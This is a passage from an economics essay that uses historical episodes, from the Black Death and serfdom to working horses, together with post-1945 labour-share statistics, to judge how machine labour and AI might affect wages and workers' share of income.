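Their findings also do not overturn Clark's result about pay. A labourer who works twice as many days at the same daily rate earns twice as much in a year, but the employer still pays the same for each day's work. The regularity that matters to forecasters links hourly pay to hourly output, and day wages are closer to hourly pay than annual incomes are. Humphries and Weisdorf's evidence matters more for living standards, and suggests that workers gave up leisure for many of the early gains.

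Longer working years also affect estimates of technology, because they increase the supply of labour without any growth in population. When Bouscasse and colleagues include this change, they still find no progress before 1600, but their estimates of the later growth rates rise to 3% and 6% a decade.

### A low wage without a low labour share

By the wage identity, pay can be low either because labour's share of output is small or because each worker produces little. Low pay therefore does not necessarily mean that landowners and employers took most of the output.

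Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labour received an average of 68% of English income from 1260 to 1850. The share rose after the Black Death, peaked at over 80% in the late sixteenth century, fell below 60% during early industrialisation and then recovered to about 65%. If these figures are right, labour's share in a Malthusian economy was at least as large as it is in rich countries now.

Workers' share of income peaked just before 1600, when they were much poorer than they would be in 1850. An unskilled man's annual income bought an estimated 1.3 baskets at the peak and 3.3 by 1850. The population had largely recovered from the plague by the time of the peak, so the share did not simply fall as labour became more plentiful.

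This series is more reliable for changes in labour's share than for its level. Humphries and Weisdorf compare annual earnings with output per person and set the scale by assuming that labour's share was 60% in 1800. If it was 50%, the series average falls to 57% and its range to between 50% and 67%. The trend is also right only if the working proportion of the population stayed constant and unskilled men's pay moved in line with everybody else's, because the method divides one worker's earnings by output per person.

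The output figures are in dispute too. They come from a series by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry and colleagues, in which farm output grows fourfold between 1270 and 1870. Clark, in *Growth or stagnation?*, argues that it must have grown far less. He tests whether the farms of 1300, on the Broadberry figures, would have offered enough harvest work to occupy the labour force, and whether each farm worker produced more than he earned. Clark and McComb, in *Before the Dawn*, argue from evidence on workers' meals, meat consumption, height and housing that medieval living standards were high. If medieval output was higher than Broadberry and colleagues estimate, labour's share of it was lower. For example, a share of 70% would become 56% if output per person was a quarter higher.

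*The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209-2008* also points to a lower labour share before industrialisation. It finds that real wages grew faster than output per person during and after the Industrial Revolution, and that unskilled workers gained most from modern growth until recently. If hours worked per person and relative prices had not changed, the faster growth in wages would mean that labour's share had risen.

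The lowest estimates come from the slope of wages against population. In their full model, Bouscasse and colleagues put the pre-industrial exponents in the production function at 0.54 for land, 0.23 for capital and 0.23 for labour. It is tempting to interpret these as shares of income, which would leave workers with less than a quarter. But the slope reveals the shares directly only if the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is one. Otherwise, in the simple version with two inputs,

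land's share = elasticity of substitution × α

With α at 0.70 and an elasticity of one, land receives 70% of income and labour 30%. With an elasticity of 0.66, which Bouscasse and colleagues take from another study, land receives 46% and labour 54%. An elasticity of about 0.46 would give labour the 68% that Humphries and Weisdorf report. The same wages and populations are therefore consistent with very different divisions of income, and nobody has measured the medieval elasticity well enough to tell which division is right.

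Low output per worker explains pre-industrial poverty even if labour's share was at the bottom of this range. Giving workers the entire output would have raised their pay by 47% if their share was 68%, and multiplied it by a little more than four if their share was 23%. Average income in Western Europe and the United States has since grown more than twentyfold, which no redistribution of pre-industrial output could have achieved. Forecasters therefore cannot infer from medieval wages that plentiful labour must receive a small share of income.

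### Applying the records to machine labour

The slope of wages against population is the most useful number in these records for a forecast about AI, because it measures how pay changes when more labour works with a fixed input. But the slope reflects how much the pre-industrial economy depended on land. In 1560, draught animals, people and firewood supplied 88% of the energy used in England and Wales, and all three needed fields or forests. By 1850 they supplied 7% and coal supplied 92%. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on land in the production function fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860.

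Land now receives at most 5% of income. If the elasticity of substitution is still 0.66 and inputs other than land grow in proportion to labour, doubling labour would lower the wage by about 5%, compared with 38% in medieval England. A forecast should use the medieval figure only if another input becomes as important and as hard to expand as land was then. Electricity or factory capacity might be such an input for a few years.

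Population records provide almost no evidence about how quickly machine labour would accumulate. Estimates of the half-life of population's adjustment to higher wages differ by a factor of more than ten, but even the shortest is decades, because people need time to grow up. Computing capacity for AI has been doubling about every ten months. Workers competing with machines therefore could not count on the generation or more of higher wages that past workers could enjoy before population caught up.

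Forecasters cannot carry over labour shares from before 1800, because owners of land and capital then had no substitute for a whole worker. The closest thing in these records to replaceable labour is muscle power. In 1560 draught animals already consumed more energy than people did, and by 1850 coal supplied about 25 times as much energy as people. Much of the coal provided heat, but steam engines also took over heavy physical work. Real wages still rose after the 1820s, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that the exponent on labour increased from 0.23 to 0.36 between 1760 and 1860. Steam engines still needed people to build, tend and repair them, and horses needed drivers. The English experience is therefore evidence about replacing one human ability while the others remain necessary.

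## Episodes in which labour became scarcer or more plentiful

Long-run data on wages and population do not make clear which one caused the other to change. Plagues, expulsions, floods and changes in immigration law give better evidence, because they change the number of workers for reasons that have little to do with pay. Economists have studied several such losses of labour in detail. They have also studied industrial economies where employers had a large reserve of workers and pay rose little for decades while output grew.

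### The Black Death

Plague reached Sicily in October 1347 and within about five years killed 30% to 50% of the population of Europe and the Middle East. Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2020), in *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, call it a comparatively pure population shock, because it killed people but left land, buildings, tools and livestock intact. Death rates varied between cities largely by chance. About 80% of people died in Trento and 45% in nearby Verona, and cities' death rates were not correlated with their size, density or access to trade.

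A simple model of land and labour gives a prediction to compare with the records. Suppose land initially receives 40% of output, 40% of the people die, and the elasticity of substitution between land and labour is 0.6, an estimate for pre-industrial England that Jedwab and colleagues cite.

| | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Total output | −28% |
| Output per worker | +20% |
| Wage | +36% |
| Total rent | −42% |
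| Labour share | 60% to 68% |

In England, real wages at first fell by about 20% in the two years after the plague arrived in 1348, and output per head fell by 6%. Crops rotted, building work stopped, and prices rose by 27% because the survivors had as much money as before but fewer goods to buy. In Florence, the real wages of unskilled workers rose by 87% between 1348 and 1350, and those of skilled workers by 27%. The city let urban pay rise but held down the pay of rural labourers, who also faced inflated food prices.

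From 1349, the English rules known as the Statute of Labourers strictly limited money wages to prevent any rise. The limits worked during the 1350s but then became less effective, because a landlord who obeyed them risked having nobody to work the land. Workers who broke their contracts paid fines that were small compared with what a new employer would offer.

Real wages in England then rose until the mid-fifteenth century, and rents fell. Estimates from a few Italian and Savoyard records put the richest tenth's share of wealth at 65% to 70% in the early fourteenth century and about 50% by 1450. English counties with lower death rates later lost more villages, which Jedwab and colleagues attribute to workers leaving for places where the plague had killed more people and wages were higher.

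Output per head rose much less than wages in England. The model predicts a gap of this kind, because with an elasticity below one, labour's share rises when workers become scarce. But with fewer people, trade also shrank, workers could specialise less, and they worked fewer days. Holidays that fell on weekdays or Saturdays rose from between 20 and 27 a year to about 40, and one historian estimates that peasants cut their working year from 264 days to between 200 and 210. Some economists think workers took part of the gain from higher pay as leisure. John Hatcher, a historian of the period, replies that farm labourers could not find steady work at the high daily rates in the records. In either case, daily wages overstate the gain in annual income.

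Having fewer workers raised pay only in some places. Spain already had few people for its land, and output per head declined after the plague. In Egypt, farming depended on irrigation works that took about the same labour to maintain no matter how many people they fed. When too few people remained, the works fell into disrepair, fields flooded and harvests shrank. Real wages in Cairo fell during the century after the plague. The model leaves out this possibility because it assumes a smaller workforce can always farm on a smaller scale.

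The size of the gain also depends on the share of income that goes to land and other natural resources. Jedwab and colleagues calculate that the plague could have raised income per head by 50% only if that share was 75% to 80%, which is higher than the estimates of land's share in the previous section. With resources at 5% of income, as today, the same formula implies that losing 40% of the population would raise income per head by just 2% to 3% once the capital stock had adjusted, so forecasters can use the Black Death to predict the direction of the effect but not its size.

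### Landlords who responded with coercion

About half the people of England were serfs in 1300, and lords could take everything the serfs produced beyond subsistence. The proportion fell to 35% by 1400, and by 1500 only a few thousand serfs remained. In eastern Europe, where labour was also scarce, landlords imposed or tightened serfdom after 1500 and kept it until the nineteenth century.

*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) explains why scarce labour can lead to coercion. Where good land is free, people can farm for themselves, so an employer has to offer them at least as much as they could grow alone. Suppose a family can grow 20 sacks of grain on free land and needs 8 to live. Landlords who compete for workers must let the family keep nearly all 20, so they collect almost no rent. If the law ties the family to one estate, the competition ends and the landlord can take up to 12 sacks.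 Domar concludes that a country can combine any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three.

His main example is Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. The state needed a large army and lacked the tax revenue to pay for it, so it gave soldiers estates to live on. Meanwhile it conquered the Volga region, and peasants left central Russia for the better soil there. This left the soldiers with too few people to work their land, and under pressure from them the government gradually took away the peasants' right to move.

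Domar admits that his theory cannot explain England, where landlords had the same motive after the plague, yet serfdom disappeared. He suggests that the landlords could not agree, because those who had lost most of their workers gained from letting peasants move, while those who had lost few wanted to stop them. Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky later built a model that allows for both outcomes, because scarcity raises both the value of the work a landlord can force out of a serf and what the serf could earn by leaving. Western towns gave runaways somewhere to go, while Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns. Barcelona lost 36% of its people to the plague and regained its old population within five years, and Jedwab and colleagues find that migration was the main reason cities recovered.

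In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) tested Domar's theory on 11,349 villages in Bohemia, using a 1757 tax register that recorded how many days of forced labour each village owed. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour, a difference Klein and Ogilvie call neither huge nor trivial. All the villages had the same crown and laws, so differences in government cannot explain the result. This also means the comparison cannot show why Bohemia had serfdom in 1757 and England did not.

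Scarcity therefore raises pay only if workers can leave one employer for another. Domar adds that employers no longer have a reason to coerce workers when labour becomes abundant, because once wages fall to subsistence, a free worker costs hardly more than a slave. Land then becomes the asset worth owning. Cheap machine labour would weaken the motive for coercion in the same way, but it would also weaken the competition between employers that raised English wages.

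### The expulsion of the Moriscos

In 1609 the Spanish crown decreed the expulsion of the Moriscos, Muslims who had converted to Christianity and their descendants. They made up about a third of the population of the Kingdom of Valencia, according to *Local institutions and human capital formation in pre-industrial societies* (Beltrán Tapia, Díez-Minguela and colleagues, 2023). Like the plague, the expulsion left the same amount of land with many fewer people to work it.

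Chaney and Hornbeck (2016), in *Economic dynamics in the Malthusian era*, find that total output fell in the districts where Moriscos had lived and output per head rose, as the Malthusian model predicts. The model also predicts a return to the old level, but this took far longer than expected, and the districts had still not fully converged in 1786, after 177 years. If the gap had halved every 30 years, as the fastest estimates in the previous section imply, less than 2% of it would have remained by then. With a half-life of 116 years, about a third would have.

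The new settlers may have received little of the higher output. Beltrán Tapia and colleagues describe harsher settlement terms than those elsewhere and find lower male literacy in former Morisco municipalities in 1860, a difference that had disappeared by 1900. *Une perspective malthusienne du repeuplement après l’expulsion des Morisques d’Espagne, 1610-1800* (Marco-Gracia and Guerrouche, 2020) uses parish registers to compare five resettled villages with three neighbouring ones where Moriscos had never lived. People in the resettled villages married younger and the population grew faster, but more of them moved away, and their wills suggest that they were poorer.

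Eight villages are a small sample, and literacy in 1860 is weak evidence of conditions in the seventeenth century. Still, the evidence fits the idea that landlords took much of what the settlers produced, which Chaney and Hornbeck also consider. Emigration from the poorer villages would also help explain why population took so long to recover. Output per head is therefore an unreliable guide to pay in this episode, because scarce workers with little power could each produce more without keeping the gain.

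### Farmers who could switch to machines

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters there depended on black labourers and sharecroppers, whom they kept on low pay with the help of discriminatory laws and the threat of violence. After the flood, planters controlled many of the relief camps and tried to use them to keep these workers. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and the Red Cross returned refugees to plantations whose owners asked for them. Many families left for Chicago and other northern cities anyway.

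*When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) uses census data on 163 counties to compare those flooded in 1927 with others in the same state that had been similar before the flood. Between 1920 and 1930, the black share of the population fell by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and it was still lower in 1970. White residents largely replaced the people who left, so the total population hardly changed. The planters lost cheap labour, and the white workers who replaced those who left probably cost more.

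Planters in the flooded counties turned to machinery. By 1940 the value of farm equipment had risen substantially more there than in the other counties, and the value of crops per resident had risen by about 45% relative to those counties. Farms also became larger. Tractors could already cut the labour needed to plant and cultivate cotton by about 30%, but southern planters had barely used them while labour was cheap. The gap in equipment kept widening until 1970, partly because mechanical cotton pickers spread.

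The evidence is weaker for another explanation, that farmers replaced old equipment destroyed by the flood with better models. If that were the cause, the other counties should have caught up as their own equipment wore out, but they fell further behind. Planters in the flooded counties also at first replaced their drowned mules with more mules. Hornbeck and Naidu checked counties near other large southern rivers, which had no comparable flood, and found no similar change. The results for later decades are less certain, because the New Deal, the Second World War and the civil rights movement also changed southern farming.

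Landowners did not profit much from the change. Land values did not rise sharply after the flood, so planters do not seem to have been overlooking a better way to farm. Cheap labour had made the old methods profitable, and planters gave them up when the labour left. Hornbeck and Naidu have no county wage data, so they can show that scarcer labour led to mechanisation but not how much it raised pay.

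The bracero programme brought Mexican labourers to American farms until the end of 1964, when the US government ended it to improve pay and employment for domestic farm workers. This excluded almost half a million braceros. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by how much they had relied on braceros. They found no detectable effect on farm wages or domestic workers' employment, and could reject the wage rise that theory predicts when farmers cannot change their methods. Farmers had adopted techniques that needed less labour and had switched to other crops.

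Failing to detect an effect does not prove that there was none. Workers from other industries might also have filled the gap and kept farm pay in line with pay elsewhere. Employment of domestic workers on farms should then have risen, but Clemens and colleagues found no sign of that either. Mechanisation explains both results. Suppose it costs a grower $30 to pick a tonne of fruit by hand and $33 to pick it by machine. A shortage of pickers can raise the cost of picking by hand by only 10% before the grower buys the machine.

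Medieval landlords had no machine that could harvest wheat, so their main way to use fewer workers was to produce something else. Many historians think they turned ploughland over to sheep, and link this to the disappearance of more than 1,300 English villages between 1350 and 1500. Domar doubted that sheep farming grew much in the first hundred years, because legal exports of English wool fell. If he was right, landlords had few ways to manage without workers, which would help to explain why wages rose so much.

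A shortage of workers raises pay only until it reaches the cost of doing the work by machine. AI that lowers this cost would also lower the limit on pay, even in an economy where the number of workers is shrinking. Ageing populations or tighter immigration rules may therefore protect wages less than some forecasts expect.

### Britain's pause in wage growth

During the early Industrial Revolution, British workers produced much more but their pay hardly rose. The economic historian Robert Allen, in an article published in 2009, named this period Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, the pause ended around 1840:

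| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780 to 1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840 to 1900 | +90% | +123% |

If the labour share was 60% in 1780, the wage identity implies that it fell to about 46% by 1840 and rose to 54% by 1900. This calculation ignores changes in working hours and differences between the price indices for wages and output. The longer English series differ on whether labour's share fell or rose during industrialisation, so the scale of the fall is open to dispute.

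Population growth is one possible cause of the pause, since Britain's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the flat wages before 1800 to it. But a growing workforce by itself should hold down output per worker as well as wages, so it does not explain why output per worker grew so much faster than pay.

Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a scarcity of capital. Factories, canals and cities required heavy investment, and most saving came from profits and rents. New technology raised the demand for capital, the rate of profit doubled, and capital's share of income grew. The larger profits paid for more investment, and once the stock of capital had caught up, wages rose along with productivity. Standard growth models produce the same sequence when the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one. On this account, a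 long pause can end without any change in policy, but only because saving could add machines but not workers.

### Surplus labour in Japan and China

W. Arthur Lewis described a different reason for flat wages in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954). In some poor countries, family farms supported more people than they needed as workers. Relatives shared the food, so each person received roughly the farm's average product, even if one worker more or less made little difference to the harvest. A factory could hire as many of these people as it wanted by paying more than they received at home. Lewis thought the gap was usually 30% or more.

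Suppose such a country has 100 workers. People on farms each produce and live on 10 units, while factory workers produce 26 and earn 13. As owners reinvest their profits, the number of factory workers rises from 10 to 50:

| | 10 in factories | 50 in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1,160 | 1,800 |
| Income from work | 1,030 | 1,150 |
| Profits | 130 | 650 |
| Labour share | 89% | 64% |

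Output per worker rises by 55% and average pay by only 12%, which is close to what Allen reports for Britain. Farm income and the factory wage both stay the same, so average pay rises only because people move from farming to factory work.

This phase ends when the reserve of farm workers runs out, which economists call the Lewis turning point. To hire workers, factories then have to outbid one another and the farms, where losing another worker would now reduce the harvest. After that, wages rise with productivity, as they do in the standard model.

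Economists disagree by decades about when Japan reached this point. John Fei and Gustav Ranis placed it around the end of the First World War. Ryoshin Minami, who compared farm wages with the marginal product of farm labour, placed it around 1960. Japan had begun to industrialise in the late nineteenth century, so the reserve lasted roughly forty years by the first estimate and eighty by the second.

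China's turning point seems to have come sooner after rapid growth began. In *China has reached the Lewis turning point* (2011), Xiaobo Zhang, Jin Yang and Shenglin Wang found from wage surveys that real wages had clearly been rising since 2003, even in the slack farming seasons, when surplus workers should have been easiest to find. John Knight, Deng Quheng and Li Shi argued the same year that many rural people were still underemployed and that restrictions on migration kept them from taking city jobs. If so, employers could run short of workers before rural surplus labour ran out. Higher farm incomes could also have raised wages by making people less willing to leave home.

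Whichever dates are right, labour in Japan and China was abundant but still necessary. Factories could not expand without hiring, so growth used up the reserve of labour that was keeping pay down. With machine labour, profits would pay for more machines, and each one would add to the reserve instead of drawing on it. A forecaster who expects AI to cause only a temporary pause in wage growth therefore needs to say which kind of work will run short of people.

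### Bargaining power and the direction of technology

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson give less weight to scarcity in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that productivity growth raises wages only if new technology increases what an additional worker contributes, for instance by creating new tasks, and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. In their account, early industrial Britain met neither condition. Textile machinery replaced skilled artisans and created mostly poorly paid factory work, much of it done by children. Trade unions were illegal until 1824, and most workers could not vote.

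Conditions improved later in the century. Railways and engineering created new occupations, unions gained secure legal status in 1871, and the reforms of 1867 and 1884 gave many working men the vote. On this reading, the pause ended because of changes in the direction of technology and the balance of power, neither of which was inevitable.

Hand-loom weavers are the standard example of workers who lost out to machines, but their history also supports an explanation based on plentiful labour. Mechanical spinning first made yarn cheap and weavers prosperous, and then the power loom replaced them. Much of the fall in their pay came early, while power looms were still few. By contemporary estimates, Britain had about 14,000 power looms in 1820 and around 240,000 hand-loom weavers. At that stage, new workers crowding into an easily learned trade probably lowered pay more than the machines did.

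The timing also counts against a purely political explanation, since on Allen's figures wages were catching up well before most working men could vote. The Black Death is further evidence against it, because English labourers' pay rose in the fourteenth century even though they had no vote and no legal unions, and the law was against them. Power mattered most in deciding whether workers could act on their scarcity, as the contrast between England and eastern Europe shows. It probably also decided who gained in the resettled Morisco districts. The direction of technology is harder to separate from scarcity, because expensive labour encourages labour-saving inventions.

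In a forecast about AI, the two explanations mostly overlap. Suppose an hour of work adds $60 to a firm's revenue, and the worker could earn $20 elsewhere. Bargaining can set the wage anywhere between $20 and $60, and a strong union might get most of the difference. If the firm can rent a machine that does the same work for $25 an hour, it will pay workers at most $25, however well organised they are. A union could still push pay above that if it could stop the firm from using the machine, and voters could tax the machine's owner. But these measures rely on law or political influence, whereas a strike relies on the employer needing the workers.

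Acemoglu and Johnson's argument about the direction of technology applies most strongly while AI can do only part of people's work. Developers can then choose between tools that take over tasks and tools that help people do new ones, and their choice affects what an additional worker is worth. This effect shrinks as machines become able to do the new tasks too.

### Working horses

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that machines might replace workers as they had replaced horses. Horses are the clearest historical case of an input that producers largely stopped using because machines could do the same work more cheaply.

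Mechanisation at first increased the demand for horses and mules. Their number in the United States rose roughly fivefold between 1840 and 1900 as railways spread, because people needed horses to get themselves and their goods to the station. Then engines took over the short journeys and the farm work as well. The number peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and fell to about 3 million by 1960. In the Mississippi region that Hornbeck and Naidu studied, where labour was cheap and tractors came late, the number stayed roughly constant until 1940 and then fell steeply. The sixty years of rising demand gave no indication that demand would fall once engines could do the whole job.

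In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), Clark describes the same decline in Britain, from 3.25 million working horses in 1901 to fewer than 2 million by 1924. He points out that there was always some wage at which all of them could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. If a horse costs £30 a year to keep and its work is worth £50, the owner keeps it. If tractors reduce the value of that work to £20, the owner sells the horse, even though it still has a comparative advantage in something.

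Horses were valued for only a few abilities, mainly strength and speed, so one engine could replace most of what they did. People are paid for many more abilities, and so far each machine has replaced only some of them. AGI with capable robots could by definition replace most of them, but current systems have not.

Two other differences would remain even then. The first is that people own assets, whereas a horse's earnings went to its owner. Someone who holds shares in the companies that make or use the machines gains from the same change that lowers their pay. For most households, though, the gain would be much smaller than the loss. At a return of 5%, replacing a $60,000 salary takes $1.2 million in assets. The Federal Reserve's 2022 survey put the median American household's net worth at about $193,000, which would yield less than $10,000 a year at that rate, and much of that wealth is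 in the family home.

Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, people can also vote to tax the owners of machines, pay themselves benefits or restrict what machines may do. Most British workers won the vote when employers needed their labour and the state would soon need them as soldiers. Nobody has yet seen how secure voting rights are in a country that needs its citizens neither as workers nor as soldiers.

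## What national accounts since 1945 show

The decades after 1945 are a fair test of the first two regularities, because production in rich countries needed people and the workforce grew slowly. In the United States the labour share stayed roughly level for half a century, then fell sharply from about 2000. Average pay has kept rising, but more slowly than productivity, and the typical worker's pay has lagged much further behind.

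### The US labour share since 1947

The most quoted labour share series comes from BLS and covers nonfarm business, about three quarters of the economy. It leaves out farms, whose income is volatile, and government and non-profit organisations, whose output statisticians estimate largely from what they pay their staff. Including those organisations would therefore raise the labour share. Pay in this series includes benefits and an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. Output is gross, meaning BLS does not subtract the cost of machines and buildings wearing out.

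The 1960 peak in the table comes from Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*; the averages come from S&P Global (2026); and the figure for 2000 comes from Crosby (2026), *A new low for American workers*.

| Period | Labour share, US nonfarm business |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1960 | 66.2% |
| 1980s average | 62.4% |
| 1990s average | 61.7% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
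| Average from 2020 to early 2026 | 55.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that the labour share of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 was a record low. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) then put the third quarter a tenth of a point lower. That difference means little, because BLS revised second-quarter pay downwards in the same release.

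The labour share fell by only about 2 percentage points between 1947 and the turn of the century, but it has fallen by about 11 since. If it were still at its 1990s average, average pay would be 17% higher at the same level of productivity.

The labour share also moves with the business cycle. *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, finds that before 2000 the share typically rose in a recession, fell during the recovery and rose again late in the expansion, when workers were hard to find. The late rise did not occur after the recessions of 2001 and 2008. The economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, calls it unusual that the share is now falling while unemployment is low.

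Even so, productivity growth has outweighed the fall in labour's share. BLS estimates that productivity grew 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019 and 2.3% a year since, or about 39% in total. If the labour share fell from 60% to 52.7% over the same years, the wage identity implies that average pay rose by about 22%, adjusted for changes in the prices of what firms sell.

### Seven rich countries

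*Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) assembles national accounts for the G7 countries from 1948 to 2010. It reports capital's share of income, and the labour shares below are the remainder. They are higher than the BLS figures because they cover the whole private economy, including housing, and are net of depreciation, the value capital loses each year through wear and obsolescence.

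| Country | Labour share, 1960s | Labour share, 1970s | Labour share, 2000s | Capital outside housing, 1960s | Capital outside housing, 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 71.8% | 75.8% | 72.4% | 21.7% | 19.4% |
| Japan | 64.6% | 69.5% | 72.9% | 31.2% | 20.1% |
| France | 75.1% | 76.2% | 71.2% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| United Kingdom | 74.0% | 77.9% | 69.3% | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| Canada | 70.9% | 69.4% | 64.2% | 22.5% | 27.2% |

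Labour's share fell from the 1970s to the 2000s in all of these countries except Japan. The German and Italian data start only around 1990, so for those two countries the fall is measured from the 1990s to the 2000s. It was 5 points in Germany and less than one point in Italy.

The size of the measured decline in the labour share depends heavily on the starting date. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman, who documented a worldwide decline, used data that begin in 1975, when labour's share in the G7 was close to its post-war peak. The American share in the 2000s was almost the same as in the 1960s. However, Rognlie's data end in 2010, so they exclude the latest part of the US decline.

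He calculates that capital's falling share added nearly half a percentage point a year to growth in corporate pay in the 25 years to 1975, and that its recovery from 1975 to 1988 subtracted slightly more. Over the whole period from 1948 to 2010, the net effect of changes in capital's share was about 0.03 points a year, so productivity accounted for almost all of the long-run growth in corporate pay.

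### Measuring pay and output

Nobody records how much of a self-employed person's income is pay for work and how much is a return on equipment and premises, so BLS assumes that their work is paid at the same hourly rate as employees' work. Suppose an electrician works 2,000 hours a year and earns $130,000, while employees average $50 an hour. BLS counts $100,000 as pay and the other $30,000 as capital income. If the electrician's earnings rise to $200,000 and employees' pay stays the same, BLS counts the whole increase as capital income.

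This assumption produced an impossible result in the 1980s, when for 17 quarters the estimated pay of the self-employed exceeded their total income. Since then it has probably understated their pay. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the decline in the BLS series to this error. After their correction, labour's share still fell by just over 4 percentage points between 1948–87 and 2010–12, according to Money and Banking's *Labor's Declining Share*.

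Taxes create a similar problem inside companies. After a 1986 tax reform, many American firms switched to "pass-through" forms, whose profits are taxed only as the owners' personal income. A doctor who owns a practice can then take as profit what used to be salary. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, find that such changes account for a third of the fall in the corporate labour share between 1978 and 2017. The Becker Friedman Institute gives that fall as 62.9% to 57.9%, so a decline of a little over 3 points remains after the correction. The two corrections cannot simply be added together, because they apply to different series.

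Depreciation matters because a firm that spends more on replacing short-lived software has less to distribute to anybody. In *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, a critique published by the Tax Foundation, DiSalvo and York put depreciation at nearly 17 cents of every dollar of US gross income. After removing depreciation and taxes on production and on profits, they find that employees received 68.3% of net private income in the second quarter of 2026, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s. They conclude that labour's share has risen and then fallen back, and is not at an unprecedented low.

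DiSalvo and York's comparison with the 1940s is misleading, because far more people worked for themselves then. Proprietors received about 18% of net income, compared with 9.1% now. Labour's share fell from 87% to 77% if all of that income counts as pay, but hardly changed if none of it does. DiSalvo and York think most of it is pay, so the net measure makes the decline smaller without removing it.

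Housing raises capital's share because national accounts count the rent homeowners would otherwise pay as capital income. In Rognlie's G7 average, housing's share of net income grew from about 3% in 1950 to nearly 10% in 2010. This growth helps explain the table above but not the record low in the BLS series, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

Comparisons of real pay with productivity depend on the price indices used, but the labour share does not, because it compares pay and output in current dollars. Suppose pay rises by 4%, the prices of what firms sell by 2% and consumer prices by 3%. Pay has then risen by about 2% relative to the prices of what firms sell, but workers can buy only about 1% more. According to the BLS, the difference between price indices explains nearly all of the gap that opened between average pay and productivity from the early 1970s to 2000. An economist should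 use output prices to judge whether workers are paid in line with what they produce, and consumer prices to judge living standards.

### Does pay still follow productivity?

The wage identity concerns average pay, but the public debate is mostly about typical pay. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a left-leaning American research group, calculates that productivity has risen by 73% since 1973 and a typical worker's hourly pay by about 12%. The productivity figure is net of depreciation. EPI attributes 80% of the gap that opened between 2000 and 2014 to rising inequality, by which it means both unequal pay and the falling labour share.

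In a paper first circulated in 2017, Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers instead asked whether pay grows faster when productivity grows faster. They compared three-year averages of the two growth rates, allowing for changes in unemployment. Between 1973 and 2016, when productivity growth was one percentage point higher, average and median pay growth was 0.7 to 1 points higher. For production and non-supervisory workers, who make up about 80% of private employees, pay growth was 0.4 to 0.7 points higher.

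Both findings can be true. Suppose each point of productivity growth adds 0.6 points to pay growth, while weaker unions and other pressures subtract 0.5 points every year. Pay then rises by 0.1% a year when productivity grows at 1%, and by 0.7% when it grows at 2%. Faster productivity growth helps workers, but pay still falls further behind productivity each year in both cases.

EPI accepts that such a link may exist but disputes its strength. When its economists added the level of unemployment to the calculation, the estimate for production workers after 1975 fell from 0.6 to 0.5. Without the late 1990s, when unemployment was low and both pay and productivity grew quickly, it fell to 0.3 and was no longer statistically significant. Pay growth that neither productivity nor unemployment explained fell from 2.5% a year before 1973 to roughly zero afterwards. EPI blames deliberate policies,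 including tolerance of higher unemployment, weaker protection for unions and a minimum wage that did not keep up.

An estimate that depends on a few good years only weakly supports a precise forecast, but the evidence does count against the idea that productivity growth no longer affects pay. Stansbury and Summers also tested whether the labour share fell faster when productivity grew faster, as it should have if technology were the main cause of the fall. They found no substantial evidence that it did.

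Neither side's estimate is easy to apply to AI. The link of 0.7 to 1 applies when everything else stays equal, but AI might raise productivity and weaken demand for workers at the same time. The estimate also comes entirely from decades in which firms needed more people, or more effective people, to expand.

### Competing causes of the decline

Karabarbounis and Neiman studied more than 50 countries and attributed about half of the decline in labour's share to cheaper investment goods, especially computers, which led firms to use more capital and less labour. Rognlie objects that if firms had accumulated enough capital to raise its share, the value of that capital should have risen relative to income. Outside housing, he finds little similarity between capital's share and its value relative to income. Robert Lawrence argues the opposite, that capital and labour are complements. In his explanation,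 technology made workers more effective faster than firms added capital, so capital became relatively scarce and its share rose. If he is right, enough investment would eventually restore labour's share.

Dominant firms may also explain part of the decline in labour's share. Rognlie estimated the return on equipment, buildings and land in the United States and found that most of the movement in capital's share came from the remainder, which he interprets as markups, the margins that firms charge above their costs. The remainder also contains any errors in the other estimates, so this evidence is only suggestive. Smith and colleagues' tax correction is consistent with this explanation, because it removes part of the apparent decline among medium-sized service firms, so manufacturing and very large "superstar" firms account for more of what remains.

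The New York Fed economists find that the falls in labour's share after the last three recessions happened almost entirely within industries, rather than through shifts between them. In an earlier BLS breakdown, which covers only employees' pay, labour's share fell from 49% to 34% between 1997 and 2014 in non-durable manufacturing, which includes food, chemicals and fuel. Over the same period it rose from 70% to 74% in professional and business services. Computers were spreading through offices in those years, so office technology did not automatically reduce labour's share where it was most used.

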